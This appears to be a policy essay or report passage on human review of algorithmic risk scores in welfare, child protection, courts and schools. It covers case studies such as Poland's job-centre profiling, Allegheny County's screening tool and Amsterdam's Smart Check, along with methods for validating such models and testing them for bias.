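The table also helps to interpret a well-known result from a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Humanwashing*. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever was better alone. The combination tended to do worse than the better one when the AI outperformed the people, and better when it didn't. Wilson and colleagues infer that improving a model may lead to poorer outcomes. That could happen if people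 check less as the model gets better, but it doesn't follow from the result. In the table, fewer errors remain after human review with each better model, even though the review goes from reducing errors to adding them.

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If the 150 errors that the reviewer corrects are wrongful refusals of rent support, and the 190 new ones are small overpayments, the review is probably worth having. It is worth having if the average corrected error does more than 1.27 times as much harm as the average new one (190 ÷ 150).

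An agency can also have officials review only the doubtful cases. Suppose it identifies 1,000 such cases, which contain 300 of the model's 500 errors. The same reviewer would correct 90 errors and introduce 14, lowering the error rate to 4.2% while reviewing a tenth of the cases. This depends on knowing which cases are doubtful, and a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

Agencies can most easily report the share of outputs that reviewers override, but that figure shows none of this. The reviewer in the first example overrides 340 outputs in 10,000. A reviewer who corrected 300 errors and introduced 40 would override the same number and cut the error rate to 2.4%. Agencies can distinguish the two only by having a sample of cases independently checked, and even then the average can hide selective adherence. If the model makes equally many errors that harm each of two groups,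 a reviewer who catches 45% of the errors for one group and 15% for the other still catches 30% overall.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), one common remedy is to have people form their own view of a case before they decide with the AI's help. An official who has already written down an answer can compare it with the model's and re-examine the case if the two differ.

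Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways to reduce overreliance on AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 participants. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the advice did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the most effective designs, so an agency that chooses a design by staff preference might pick a less effective one.

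Deciding before seeing the model's output takes extra time, and in some jobs it would use up nearly all the time the tool saves. An asylum caseworker who had to form a view from the interview transcript before opening the summary would do all the reading that the summary was meant to shorten. Deciding first adds less time when the model's output is a score and the official has to read the file anyway. An agency could also require officials to decide first in a random tenth of cases. If this eliminated the 23-minute saving from the Home Office pilot in those cases, the average loss across all cases would be 2.3 minutes, and the agency could continuously measure how often its staff and its model disagree.

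Explaining the advice is another popular remedy, but there is less evidence that it works. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Showing the European professionals how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade also did not make them noticeably better at using the advice.

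According to HCAMag, bias in the Washington experiment fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, a sorting task meant to reveal unconscious bias. The test takes only minutes, and reviewers don't need to repeat it for every case. But a 13% reduction leaves most of the bias in place, and the effect could be much smaller six months after the test.

### Green's case against oversight rules

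Many governments allow officials to use a risky model only if a person oversees it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green argues that such rules can do harm. The rules assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green finds little evidence that they can. An agency can point to its reviewer to justify a system it should never have bought, then blame the reviewer for missing the error when the system harms someone. Wilson and colleagues quote Green's argument that the rules "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

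The experiments support the first part of this argument reasonably well. The professionals in Italy and Germany did not prevent discrimination, even though the researchers had warned them about it. The second part is a claim about how agencies behave, which experiments on reviewers can't test. It is true only if some agencies adopt flawed systems that they would have rejected or fixed without the promise of human review.

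The best reply is that human oversight sometimes works, so the rules should require proof that it works in each case. The Parliament Magazine cites child welfare staff who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice. Walter (2023) argues in a policy brief that agencies should use human overseers only where they have been shown to prevent harm. Green would accept much of this. He proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before using the algorithm.

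People still disagree about what an agency should do when there is no evidence either way. Green would make the agency wait. A defender of the present rules could answer that, for systems already in use, a poor reviewer may be the only person a claimant can reach. *Better together*, an article on European AI law, connects human oversight with accountability and empathy as well as with fewer errors. Maria might reasonably want to explain her irregular shifts to a person even if that person corrects only 30% of the model's mistakes. But this helps her only if the person has time to listen and is allowed to change the decision. Otherwise she is still refused, however sympathetic the reviewer is, which is close to what Green objects to.

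### From vignettes to caseloads

Nearly all of these results come from vignettes, which are short invented cases that people judge on a screen. Vignettes let researchers change one detail, such as a teacher's background, while keeping everything else the same. Researchers also know the right answer in each vignette, which agencies often don't know in their own cases. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites estimates that 20% to 40% of decisions in an American workers' compensation programme are wrong.

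An experiment in which participants judge 12 pairs of applicants in one sitting does not reproduce the situation of an official who has approved 400 correct outputs in a row and is about to see a wrong one. Long runs of correct outputs could make officials stop checking them. They could also teach officials where the model tends to fail, if someone tells them how the cases turned out. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) is about designing trials that can detect such changes, which an experiment with a single short session will miss.

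Officials also have information that a vignette leaves out. They can phone the claimant, ask a colleague or remember the family from last year, and they often discover that a model is wrong this way. But they also have targets to meet, and a manager may ask them to explain only the decisions in which they overrode the system. It is hard to say which matters more, so a vignette could make officials look either better or worse at catching a model's errors than they are.

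A field experiment avoids some of these problems. In *Better Together?* (2025), researchers worked with an American child protection service whose staff met to discuss reports of possible abuse or neglect. When a household first came up for discussion, the researchers randomly assigned it to one of two groups. For one group, a social worker read the children's risk scores aloud. For the other, staff followed nearly the same steps without the scores. Households stayed in their group if they were reported again, so the researchers could follow what happened to the children as well as what the staff decided.

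This design can understate the model's influence if the same staff discuss both groups of households, because what they learn from the scores may affect how they judge families whose scores they are not given. The experiment also measures the effect of showing scores in only one agency, with its own staff and model. Finding out how often officials elsewhere override their models requires studies of systems in daily use.

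## Studies of officials and models at work

An agency's override rate, the share of outputs that its reviewers override, can be low for different reasons. The table shows three invented agencies that each handle 10,000 cases and whose reviewers override only wrong outputs.

| Agency | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs that reviewers notice | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 110 | 100 | 100 |
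| Tired reviewers | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Penalty for disagreeing | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |

All three agencies would report an override rate of 1%. The agency with the accurate model leaves 10 errors uncorrected, while each of the others leaves 900. Smaller caseloads might help the tired reviewers, but would do little for reviewers who see the errors and are afraid to say so.

Researchers can test in several ways whether a model influences officials. They can show officials the model's output in randomly chosen cases and withhold it in the rest, to see whether it changes decisions and what happens to people afterwards. If an agency treats people differently above a certain score, researchers can compare people just above the cut-off with people just below it, who should otherwise be much alike. Occasionally a fault causes a system to display wrong scores, and researchers can check whether officials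 follow a score when the rest of the file contradicts it. These methods can show whether officials defer to a model, but not whether they do so because they are tired or afraid. To find that out, researchers have to interview officials, or look at how much time they have and what happens to them if they disagree.

### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using a rules engine that sorted every unemployed person into one of three profiles. A counsellor interviewed the person and picked standard answers to 16 questions, the software filled in eight more answers from its records, and a formula added up the points. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. About a third were put in the third profile, which excluded them from nearly all the regular programmes, and they had no right of appeal.

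Counsellors were allowed to change the result. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors did so in 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of counsellors had done it at least once. Later research put the share of cases higher, but still below 4%.

Agreeing with the software was much easier than disagreeing. A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification, and a message warned that the system recorded all changes. There was one counsellor for every 234 unemployed people in 2014, and the average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes. If a justification took another five minutes, disagreeing would have roughly doubled the time spent on the case. *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider results in detail and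 also feared repercussions from their supervisors. Reviewers in Poland were therefore overworked and also faced a penalty for disagreeing, and we can't tell from the override rate which mattered more.

It also can't show whether the formula was accurate. According to an internal ministry report from 2013, officials tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others. They did not fit it to data on who found work, so there was no correct profile to check an override against.

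The low override rate also understates counsellors' discretion, because it counted only changes to the final result. Counsellors entered most of the answers, so they could influence a profile before the software calculated it. For example, the list of reasons why someone might struggle to find work did not include homelessness. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" if a homeless person's main problem seemed to be having no address, and a lack of "self-presentation" if it seemed to be hygiene. Another approach was to make sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever their score. Jobseekers could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked.

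*How Context Matters*, a mixed-methods study of the same system, argues that research on human oversight has focused on reviewers' mental limits and neglected their working conditions. The Polish case supports this, because even a counsellor with no automation bias would have had little reason to spend five minutes disagreeing with the computer's output.

Poland's audit office found the profiling system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and 44% of job centres said in a government evaluation that it was useless in their daily work. But the government abolished profiling in 2019 because of a legal defect. The constitutional court, the Trybunał Konstytucyjny, had ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have decided which personal data the tool could use. The court also criticised the lack of legal rules for people who wanted to ask for a different profile.

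### A fault in Allegheny County

In August 2016, Allegheny County gave the staff of its child abuse hotline the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the model that scores families from 1 to 20. Staff listen to a caller's concerns, can look up the family's records, and decide whether to send an investigator. The score reflects the estimated chances that someone will call about a child again or that the authorities will remove the child from home. If the removal score is 18 or more, the screen shows a "mandatory" label, and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

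The county later discovered that the software had read some of the families' records as zeros, so staff had sometimes seen the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to test whether staff followed the score blindly. They recalculated the correct scores for 11,802 calls up to December 2017 and compared them with the scores staff had seen.

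Staff relied on more than the displayed score when deciding which families to investigate. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. The investigators' findings suggest that these were good decisions. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

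Staff were not as good at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of families who had a mandatory label only because of the fault, modestly less than the 66% of all families with the label. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that staff corrected overestimates. Most of the errors were small, so staff did not often have to respond to a wildly wrong score.

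Staff may not have realised that any score was wrong. If a caller describes a child with unexplained bruises, an official can decide to investigate without wondering why the score is only 12. This safeguard is still useful, but it works only when the official has other information and gives it enough weight.

Staff didn't ignore the tool either. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the families it would have labelled mandatory. Afterwards they investigated 71% of such families, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

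Allegheny and Poland both made it harder for staff to disagree with the tool than to agree with it. Allegheny's staff still overrode about a third of mandatory labels, while Polish counsellors changed fewer than one result in a hundred. Requiring staff to justify an override therefore doesn't always stop them from disagreeing. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that Allegheny's staff could still see the original records and had learned to read them before they began using the tool.

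Staff checks on a model's scores may weaken as experienced workers leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool existed. The newer workers did not necessarily decide worse, since the score may have been right when the senior workers disagreed with it. But an agency that tests a tool only on its first users may overestimate how well staff will check it ten years later.

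### The racial gap with and without staff

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues asked what would have happened in Allegheny if the tool had decided alone. The county then told them that it used different data and sent them a new file, which they analysed in *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table shows the new results for calls in which staff had a choice.

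| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Staff decisions led to a smaller racial gap than there would have been if the agency had investigated every child the tool rated as high risk, but the gap hardly changed from before staff had the tool.

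The imaginary agency would also have investigated 58% of all children, more than the real one did, which affects the size of the gap. If it had investigated only children with the mandatory label, it would have investigated 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. That gap of 11.7 points would still have been wider than the one staff produced, even though the agency would have investigated far fewer families.

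Interviews help explain the difference. An article about the study by the research group GroupLens (2022) describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. A prison term from ten years ago, the worker said, "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The tool's inputs include the criminal history of adults connected to the child, but it cannot assess whether an old conviction still matters.

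A smaller gap does not necessarily mean better decisions, because staff could also narrow it by missing Black children who are in danger. The evidence on accuracy is inconclusive. In the original analysis, the tool alone was correct for 51.0% of children and staff using it for 46.5%. With the new data, the tool was correct for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They also point out that staff were not trying to predict the outcomes used to measure their accuracy.

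Rittenhouse (2026) found that introducing the tool reduced the county's gaps between Black and white children, both in decisions to investigate and in removals from home. An analysis of errors suggested that children of both races were better off. Rhema Vaithianathan, one of the tool's developers, co-authored an earlier version of this research. The result is compatible with the table, because a tool that would produce a wide gap by itself can still help staff narrow theirs, for instance by showing them that a family they were worried about has a low score.

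### A randomised trial in Colorado

The child protection trial in *Better Together?* provides the best evidence on whether such a tool helps children. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran the trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. It covered 4,681 children, and staff could see the scores of only some of them, chosen at random. The score estimated a child's chance of going into foster care within two years, from under 0.5% for a score of 1 to 48% for a score of 20. Teams of about five people discussed each report and had to agree on what to do.

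Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, so the results did not depend on what the agency noticed. They combined six measures, including injuries, urgent admissions and exposure to drugs or alcohol, into one index.

| Outcome when staff could see scores | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Combined harm index | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Admissions with an injury | −21% | 0.068 |
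| Visits related to substance abuse or exposure | −44% | 0.063 |
| High-priority admissions | −13% | 0.112 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the scores had no effect. Injury admissions fell from about 17 per 100 children to 13. Children who went into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than the others, and the effect on the index was about a ninth of that difference.

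These results are encouraging but not conclusive. All six measures improved, but the combined result is only just significant at the usual 0.05 level. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them. A simple count of the relevant hospital visits fell by 13%, with a p-value of 0.100. They found no significant change in repeat reports or removals from home, although the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals. The trial also belongs to a research programme co-led by Vaithianathan, whose team also built this tool.

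Surprisingly, staff did not investigate high-scoring children more often than before, even though they wrote down the scores in at least 73% of the discussions in which they could see them. The total number of investigations did not rise either. An agency that tracked only how often staff followed the scores would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

Staff with the score investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthy. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summed up a family's history, so staff could think about what was new. Notes from the meetings fit this explanation, since teams with the score seemed to pay more attention to changes in the family's circumstances. The model did not use the current allegation, so a child with no previous reports could get a low score even if the caller described sexual abuse, which staff must investigate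 by law. A child with a long history could get a high score even if the new call was about something trivial.

The results on race are less certain. When staff did not see the scores, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, but the two rates were similar when staff saw the scores. However, only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23 children. The differences in harm between advantaged and disadvantaged children also appeared to shrink, but the change was not statistically significant.

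Grimon and Mills calculate that staff with the tool probably did better than the tool would have done alone. No group in the trial relied on the tool alone, because the law did not allow it to make the decisions. Discussions took about as long with the scores as without them. Grimon and Mills cite a similar trial in another agency that found a small reduction in discussion time, but the pandemic disrupted that trial too much to show what happened to the children. When the Colorado trial ended, the county made the scores available for all families.

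### Judges and pretrial scores

Imai and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge making bail decisions saw Public Safety Assessment scores in randomly chosen cases. The scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did after release. They had little effect on racial differences in the decisions, but may have widened an existing difference in how men and women were treated.

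This is nearly the reverse of the Colorado result. If the judge would have reached the same decision without seeing the score, the judge's decisions would often agree with the assessment even though the score had no influence. A court could mistake this agreement for automation bias, and only a comparison with cases where the judge saw no score would reveal the mistake.

Judges also differ from caseworkers, so it is risky to apply results about one to the other. A judge hears from both sides, decides in open court and does not need a supervisor's permission to disagree with a score. A hotline worker talks to an anxious caller, and the family may never learn that somebody reported them. The studies also differ in size, with a single judge in Imai and colleagues' study and about 170 workers in the Colorado trial.

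Other research on courts gives less support to human discretion. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where the racial gap in detention grew after judges began to receive risk scores. Judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely. A statewide average override rate would have hidden both patterns.

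Finding out whether the score alone would do better than a judge is harder, because nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have come back to court. *Triage Score* (2026) sets out a method for this and applies it to a newer randomised trial in Utah, comparing judges alone, judges with the score, and the score alone. Random assignment allows a direct comparison of judges with and without the score. But the score never decided a case by itself, so its results have to be estimated from similar defendants whom judges released. This works only if the analysts know everything that influenced the judges. The Utah researchers had all the information available to judges at the time, which makes the assumption more plausible than usual.

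### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. It used more than 40 facts about each middle-school student, such as test scores and family income, to estimate the student's chance of finishing high school on time. School staff could log on to see the results and decide for themselves what to do.

The predictions of which Wisconsin students would graduate on time were fairly accurate. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) found that nearly 97% of students in the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 70% of those in the high-risk group and about 90% of all students in the state. A teacher who assumed that a high-risk student would not graduate on time would therefore usually have been wrong.

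To estimate whether the label helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared students on either side of the cut-off between risk groups. Suppose the high-risk group includes students with a predicted graduation chance below 78%. A student at 77.9% gets the label and a student at 78.1% doesn't, although they are practically the same. If students just below the cut-off graduate more often than those just above it, the likely reason is the label or whatever schools did because of it.

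The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%. The system may have helped many students or none. The method measures the effect only for students near the cut-off, so it provides little evidence about those in the most serious trouble.

It is unclear from this what the schools did with the warnings. About two thirds of them logged on regularly, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that the state gave schools no rules for acting on a score and did not systematically record what help students received. An average effect of 5 points could mean that a third of the labelled students got tutoring that raised their chance of graduating by 15 points, or that all of them got help that was a third as effective. The state should pay for more tutoring in the first case and look for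 a better kind of help in the second.

Randomized trials of similar systems have not shown much more benefit. In one that Perdomo and colleagues cite, about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states adopted an early warning system. After a year, slightly fewer of their students were chronically absent than at the other schools, but the system had no effect on suspensions or low grades.

Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin did not need to score individual students. Its school districts are so unequal that facts about a student's school and district were enough to choose a group who would benefit from help at least as much as students identified by individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that targeting whole schools would also be "much more actionable". Choosing by school is easier to explain to parents than choosing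 by a student's probability of dropping out, but a struggling student in a successful school could miss out. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying the finding to places with a very different geography, such as New York City.

The scores were more accurate for non-white students than for white students, yet the system could still rank white students above non-white students with the same real risk. Scores can rank people well within each of two groups but be too low for one group, so a common cut-off misses more of the at-risk people in that group.

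### Why officials do better at work than in experiments

The child protection studies report better results for human judgement than most of the laboratory experiments do, mainly because the staff had information that the model lacked. Suppose a model misses 20 of every 100 children in danger and a caseworker also misses 20. If both rely on the same records, they may miss the same 20. If the caseworker relies on the phone call instead, and the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, only four children are missed by both. Using both sets of warnings also produces more false alarms, unless the caseworker can tell which of the model's warnings to ignore. Vignettes usually leave out this kind of independent information.

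The staff in Allegheny and Colorado also had experience and the freedom to disagree, and in Colorado they decided as a team. Polish counsellors had about five minutes, a warning on the screen and often no private room for asking personal questions. The Polish evidence also comes from the field, and it is at least as discouraging as any laboratory finding.

Some of the difference comes from what researchers measure. Experiments usually record whether people follow wrong advice, while the Colorado trial recorded whether children got hurt. A team could accept some bad scores and still protect more children overall because the good scores helped more often.

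The field studies may also make officials look better than they are, because researchers can study only agencies that let them in. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that faults like Allegheny's are not uncommon, but that organisations rarely disclose them. An agency that admits a fault and hands over its data probably also listens when its staff report that a score looks wrong.

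## Audits and pilots that measure effects on people

The evidence that Allegheny County's staff caught some wrong scores exists only because a software fault produced those scores. An agency can also look for a model's mistakes deliberately, before the model affects anyone. The usual first test uses past cases that the builders held back from training. It measures only how well the model reproduces the agency's records, which may be very different from the truth about its claimants.

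### What past cases leave out

An agency knows the truth only about people it has investigated. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because earlier officials chose which cases would get an answer, or label.

Suppose 10% of claimants in both the north and the south of a city have an error in their claim. Inspectors checked 1,000 northern claimants at random and found 100 errors. In the south they checked only 200 people, all after tip-offs from neighbours, and also found 100. The files don't mention the tip-offs. A model trained on some of these 1,200 files will predict that southern claimants are five times as likely to have errors, and a back-test on the rest won't reveal the mistake, because those files were selected in the same way.

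The remedy is to check some people at random, as the French benefit offices did to build their model. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does this on a large scale to estimate how much it loses to fraud and error. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), the department takes statistical samples from five or six benefits a year, and 91% of its benefit spending in 2025–26 was subject to sampling. Random checks bother many honest people, but without them an agency can't learn about errors among people nobody suspects.

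A correct flag can still harm the person flagged. Suppose a model flags Maria's claim because she overstated her rent by £10 a week, and the agency stops all her payments for six weeks while it investigates. The flag would count as a success in every accuracy statistic, although she might lose her home. So the agency also has to measure what happens to people after they are flagged.

### A validation plan

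An agency that wants to use a model to choose which claims to investigate could test it like this:

1. Before seeing any results, it writes down what the model should achieve, which groups it will compare, which kind of error matters most and what result would end the project.
2. The model scores new claims for several months while staff handle them as before. Nobody acts on the scores.
3. Staff thoroughly check a random sample of these claims, including some with low scores, without knowing any of the scores.
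4. The agency calculates the false positive and false negative rates for each group.
5. It calculates the same rates for the old process, using the same claims.
6. If the model does better, the agency begins a live pilot. Chance decides which high-scoring claims go to investigators and which go through the old process. The agency then records delays, lost payments, withdrawn claims and appeals in both groups.
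7. It stops if the results break the rule it wrote at the start.

The checkers in step 3 must not know the scores because a high score can affect what they find. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025) cites interviews with Dutch officials who handled childcare benefit claims with high risk scores. The officials said they may have searched the evidence extra carefully for something to confirm the score. Step 6 includes withdrawn claims because many people who lose a benefit never appeal, as in Brazil.

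The number of checks depends on how small a gap the agency wants to find. Suppose the false positive rate is 5% in one group and 8% in another. The agency wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no gap. The number of people without errors that it needs in each group is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 follows from the two chosen probabilities. The result is about 1,060 people per group. Staff can't tell in advance who has an error, so they have to check more people than that. If 18% of people have errors, staff need to make about 2,600 checks in total.

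| False positive rates | People without errors needed per group | Total checks if 18% have errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 1,050 |
| 5% and 8% | 1,060 | 2,600 |
| 5% and 6% | 8,160 | 19,900 |

American caseworkers needed seven and a half minutes for a broader check of a file. At that pace, 2,600 checks would take 325 hours, which a national agency could manage, but checks that involve interviews or home visits would take far longer. The total of 2,600 is based on two groups of equal size. If the group with the higher rate made up a tenth of claimants, a simple random sample would need about 8,400 checks, so the agency should sample that group more heavily.

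Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. With eight independent comparisons at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in three, even if the model treats everyone alike. One surprising gap is therefore a reason to draw a second sample before redesigning the model.

The stopping rule matters most when the results are unclear. If the agency may continue unless it finds a statistically significant gap, it has an incentive to keep the pilot small, because a small enough pilot will rarely find one. A better rule would let the agency continue only if the data rule out a gap larger than, say, three percentage points.

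### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam applied much of this plan to Smart Check, a predictive model for choosing which new welfare applications to investigate. The main account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article from an investigation by MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

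Ordinarily, a caseworker reviews each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. A city official's figures suggest that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to replace the caseworker's initial review and flag fewer applicants, a larger share of whom would have errors in their applications. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

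As precautions, Amsterdam chose an interpretable model with 15 variables and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city's entry for the model in the national algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, describes several impact assessments, training against automation bias, and a process in which a flagged application passed through three employees before a decision. The first employee used a checklist of six questions, according to Çapkurt, and applicants could opt out of scoring, though none did.

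The city also consulted the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council objected to variables such as year of birth, which the developers then removed. But in March 2022 it advised the city to abandon the project. It argued that processing every applicant's data to find fraud was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

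#### The first bias test

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so it had the problem of selective labels. Lighthouse Reports adds that the label, whether an application was "investigation worthy", was open to interpretation.

The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This was a good way to find false positives, but it could not show how many errors the model missed.

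The results for the original model depend heavily on which measure one chooses.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

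The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the fourth. Such conflicts are usually unavoidable when base rates differ. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. This measure is also practical, because an agency can calculate it by checking only the people it flags. But it understates the gap between honest applicants in the two groups. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, the false positive rate would still have been about 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones.

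By the city's measure, the model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The model did not use nationality or gender, but these differences arose because it used other variables that were correlated with them.

The city also tested its old process, which few agencies do. Caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

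#### Reweighting

To correct the bias against migrants, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose, for example, that the training files contain 100 Western applicants, 40 labelled as worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 with that label. The developers could count each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, so that both groups contribute 50 labelled cases. They would swap the two weights for the files without the label. Nationality and the label would then have no overall link in the weighted data.

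After the reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers had corrected for only one characteristic. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between nationalities in the share of flags that were wrong had grown substantially. The city had not tested for parenthood. Full-time parents had already faced a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap grew too.

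#### The live pilot

Between April and August 2023, the model scored 1,582 real applications and flagged 408 of them. Its bias had reversed, and it was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

The pilot was too small to show whether this reversal was real. Suppose half of the 408 flags were wrong and half of the applicants were women. A 22% gap would then mean that the model wrongly flagged about 14.2% of women and 11.6% of men. With so few applicants, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. The staff who decided which flags were wrong may also have had biases. They were not blind to the model's output, because their checklist included questions about the three data points that had mattered most to the model.

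Accounts of the model's performance conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased and that flags were barely more likely to be right than under the old process. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, says the model appeared to perform better and false positives fell. Çapkurt, citing a January 2024 letter from the responsible alderman, also reports that the model selected cases more effectively than the manual process. The sources also disagree on whether there was a proper comparison. The Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed the same applications, but Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare them.

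The training data may explain the reported increase in investigations. More than half of the training files had the label "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56. If 7% of applicants really needed investigation and the training files were otherwise typical, an applicant who scored 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of needing it. A higher threshold could have prevented the increase, as Lighthouse Reports points out, but would not necessarily have removed the bias.

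In November 2023 the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city council backed the alderman in April 2024. Çapkurt observes that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, so what matters is how much is acceptable. Amsterdam had not agreed on a numerical limit, which made it hard to say what another year of testing would have had to show.

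### Did validation work, or was the aim wrong?

On one reading, validation worked as intended. The city found a serious bias before the model affected anyone, tried to fix it, ran a limited pilot and ended it after fewer than 1,600 applications. Other Dutch authorities had used discriminatory models for years before outsiders exposed them.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, is uneasy about the decision to stop, because it meant returning to caseworkers, who had shown bias in the city's own test. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. The city has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

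Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thinks it did everything that guidance on responsible AI recommends and still pursued "fundamentally a bad idea". Removing bias against migrants in general would not protect migrant women, for instance, and an agency can't test every combination of characteristics. He also questions whether a government may judge people by data about others' past behaviour at all. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated, but did not think that was a reason to automate it.

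The pilot can't resolve this disagreement, because even a perfectly even-handed model would have profiled every applicant to find a small number of problems. Without the model, the city still needs a way to choose whom to investigate. Until 2007 it visited every applicant at home, which was more intrusive for most people than being scored.

The strongest criticism is that the city did not begin with a political debate about the project's aim, which would have cost very little. The Participation Council objected to the aim in March 2022, two months before the first bias test, and the city council heard about the project only in the month when the pilot was due to start. The city later estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

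De Zwart suggested using models instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply for it. Underpayment can be large. Britain's National Audit Office reports that claimants missed out on an estimated £3.7 billion in 2025–26 because of their own mistakes, compared with £6.8 billion lost to fraud. A model used to find these people would still need testing, but a wrong flag might lead only to an unnecessary letter.

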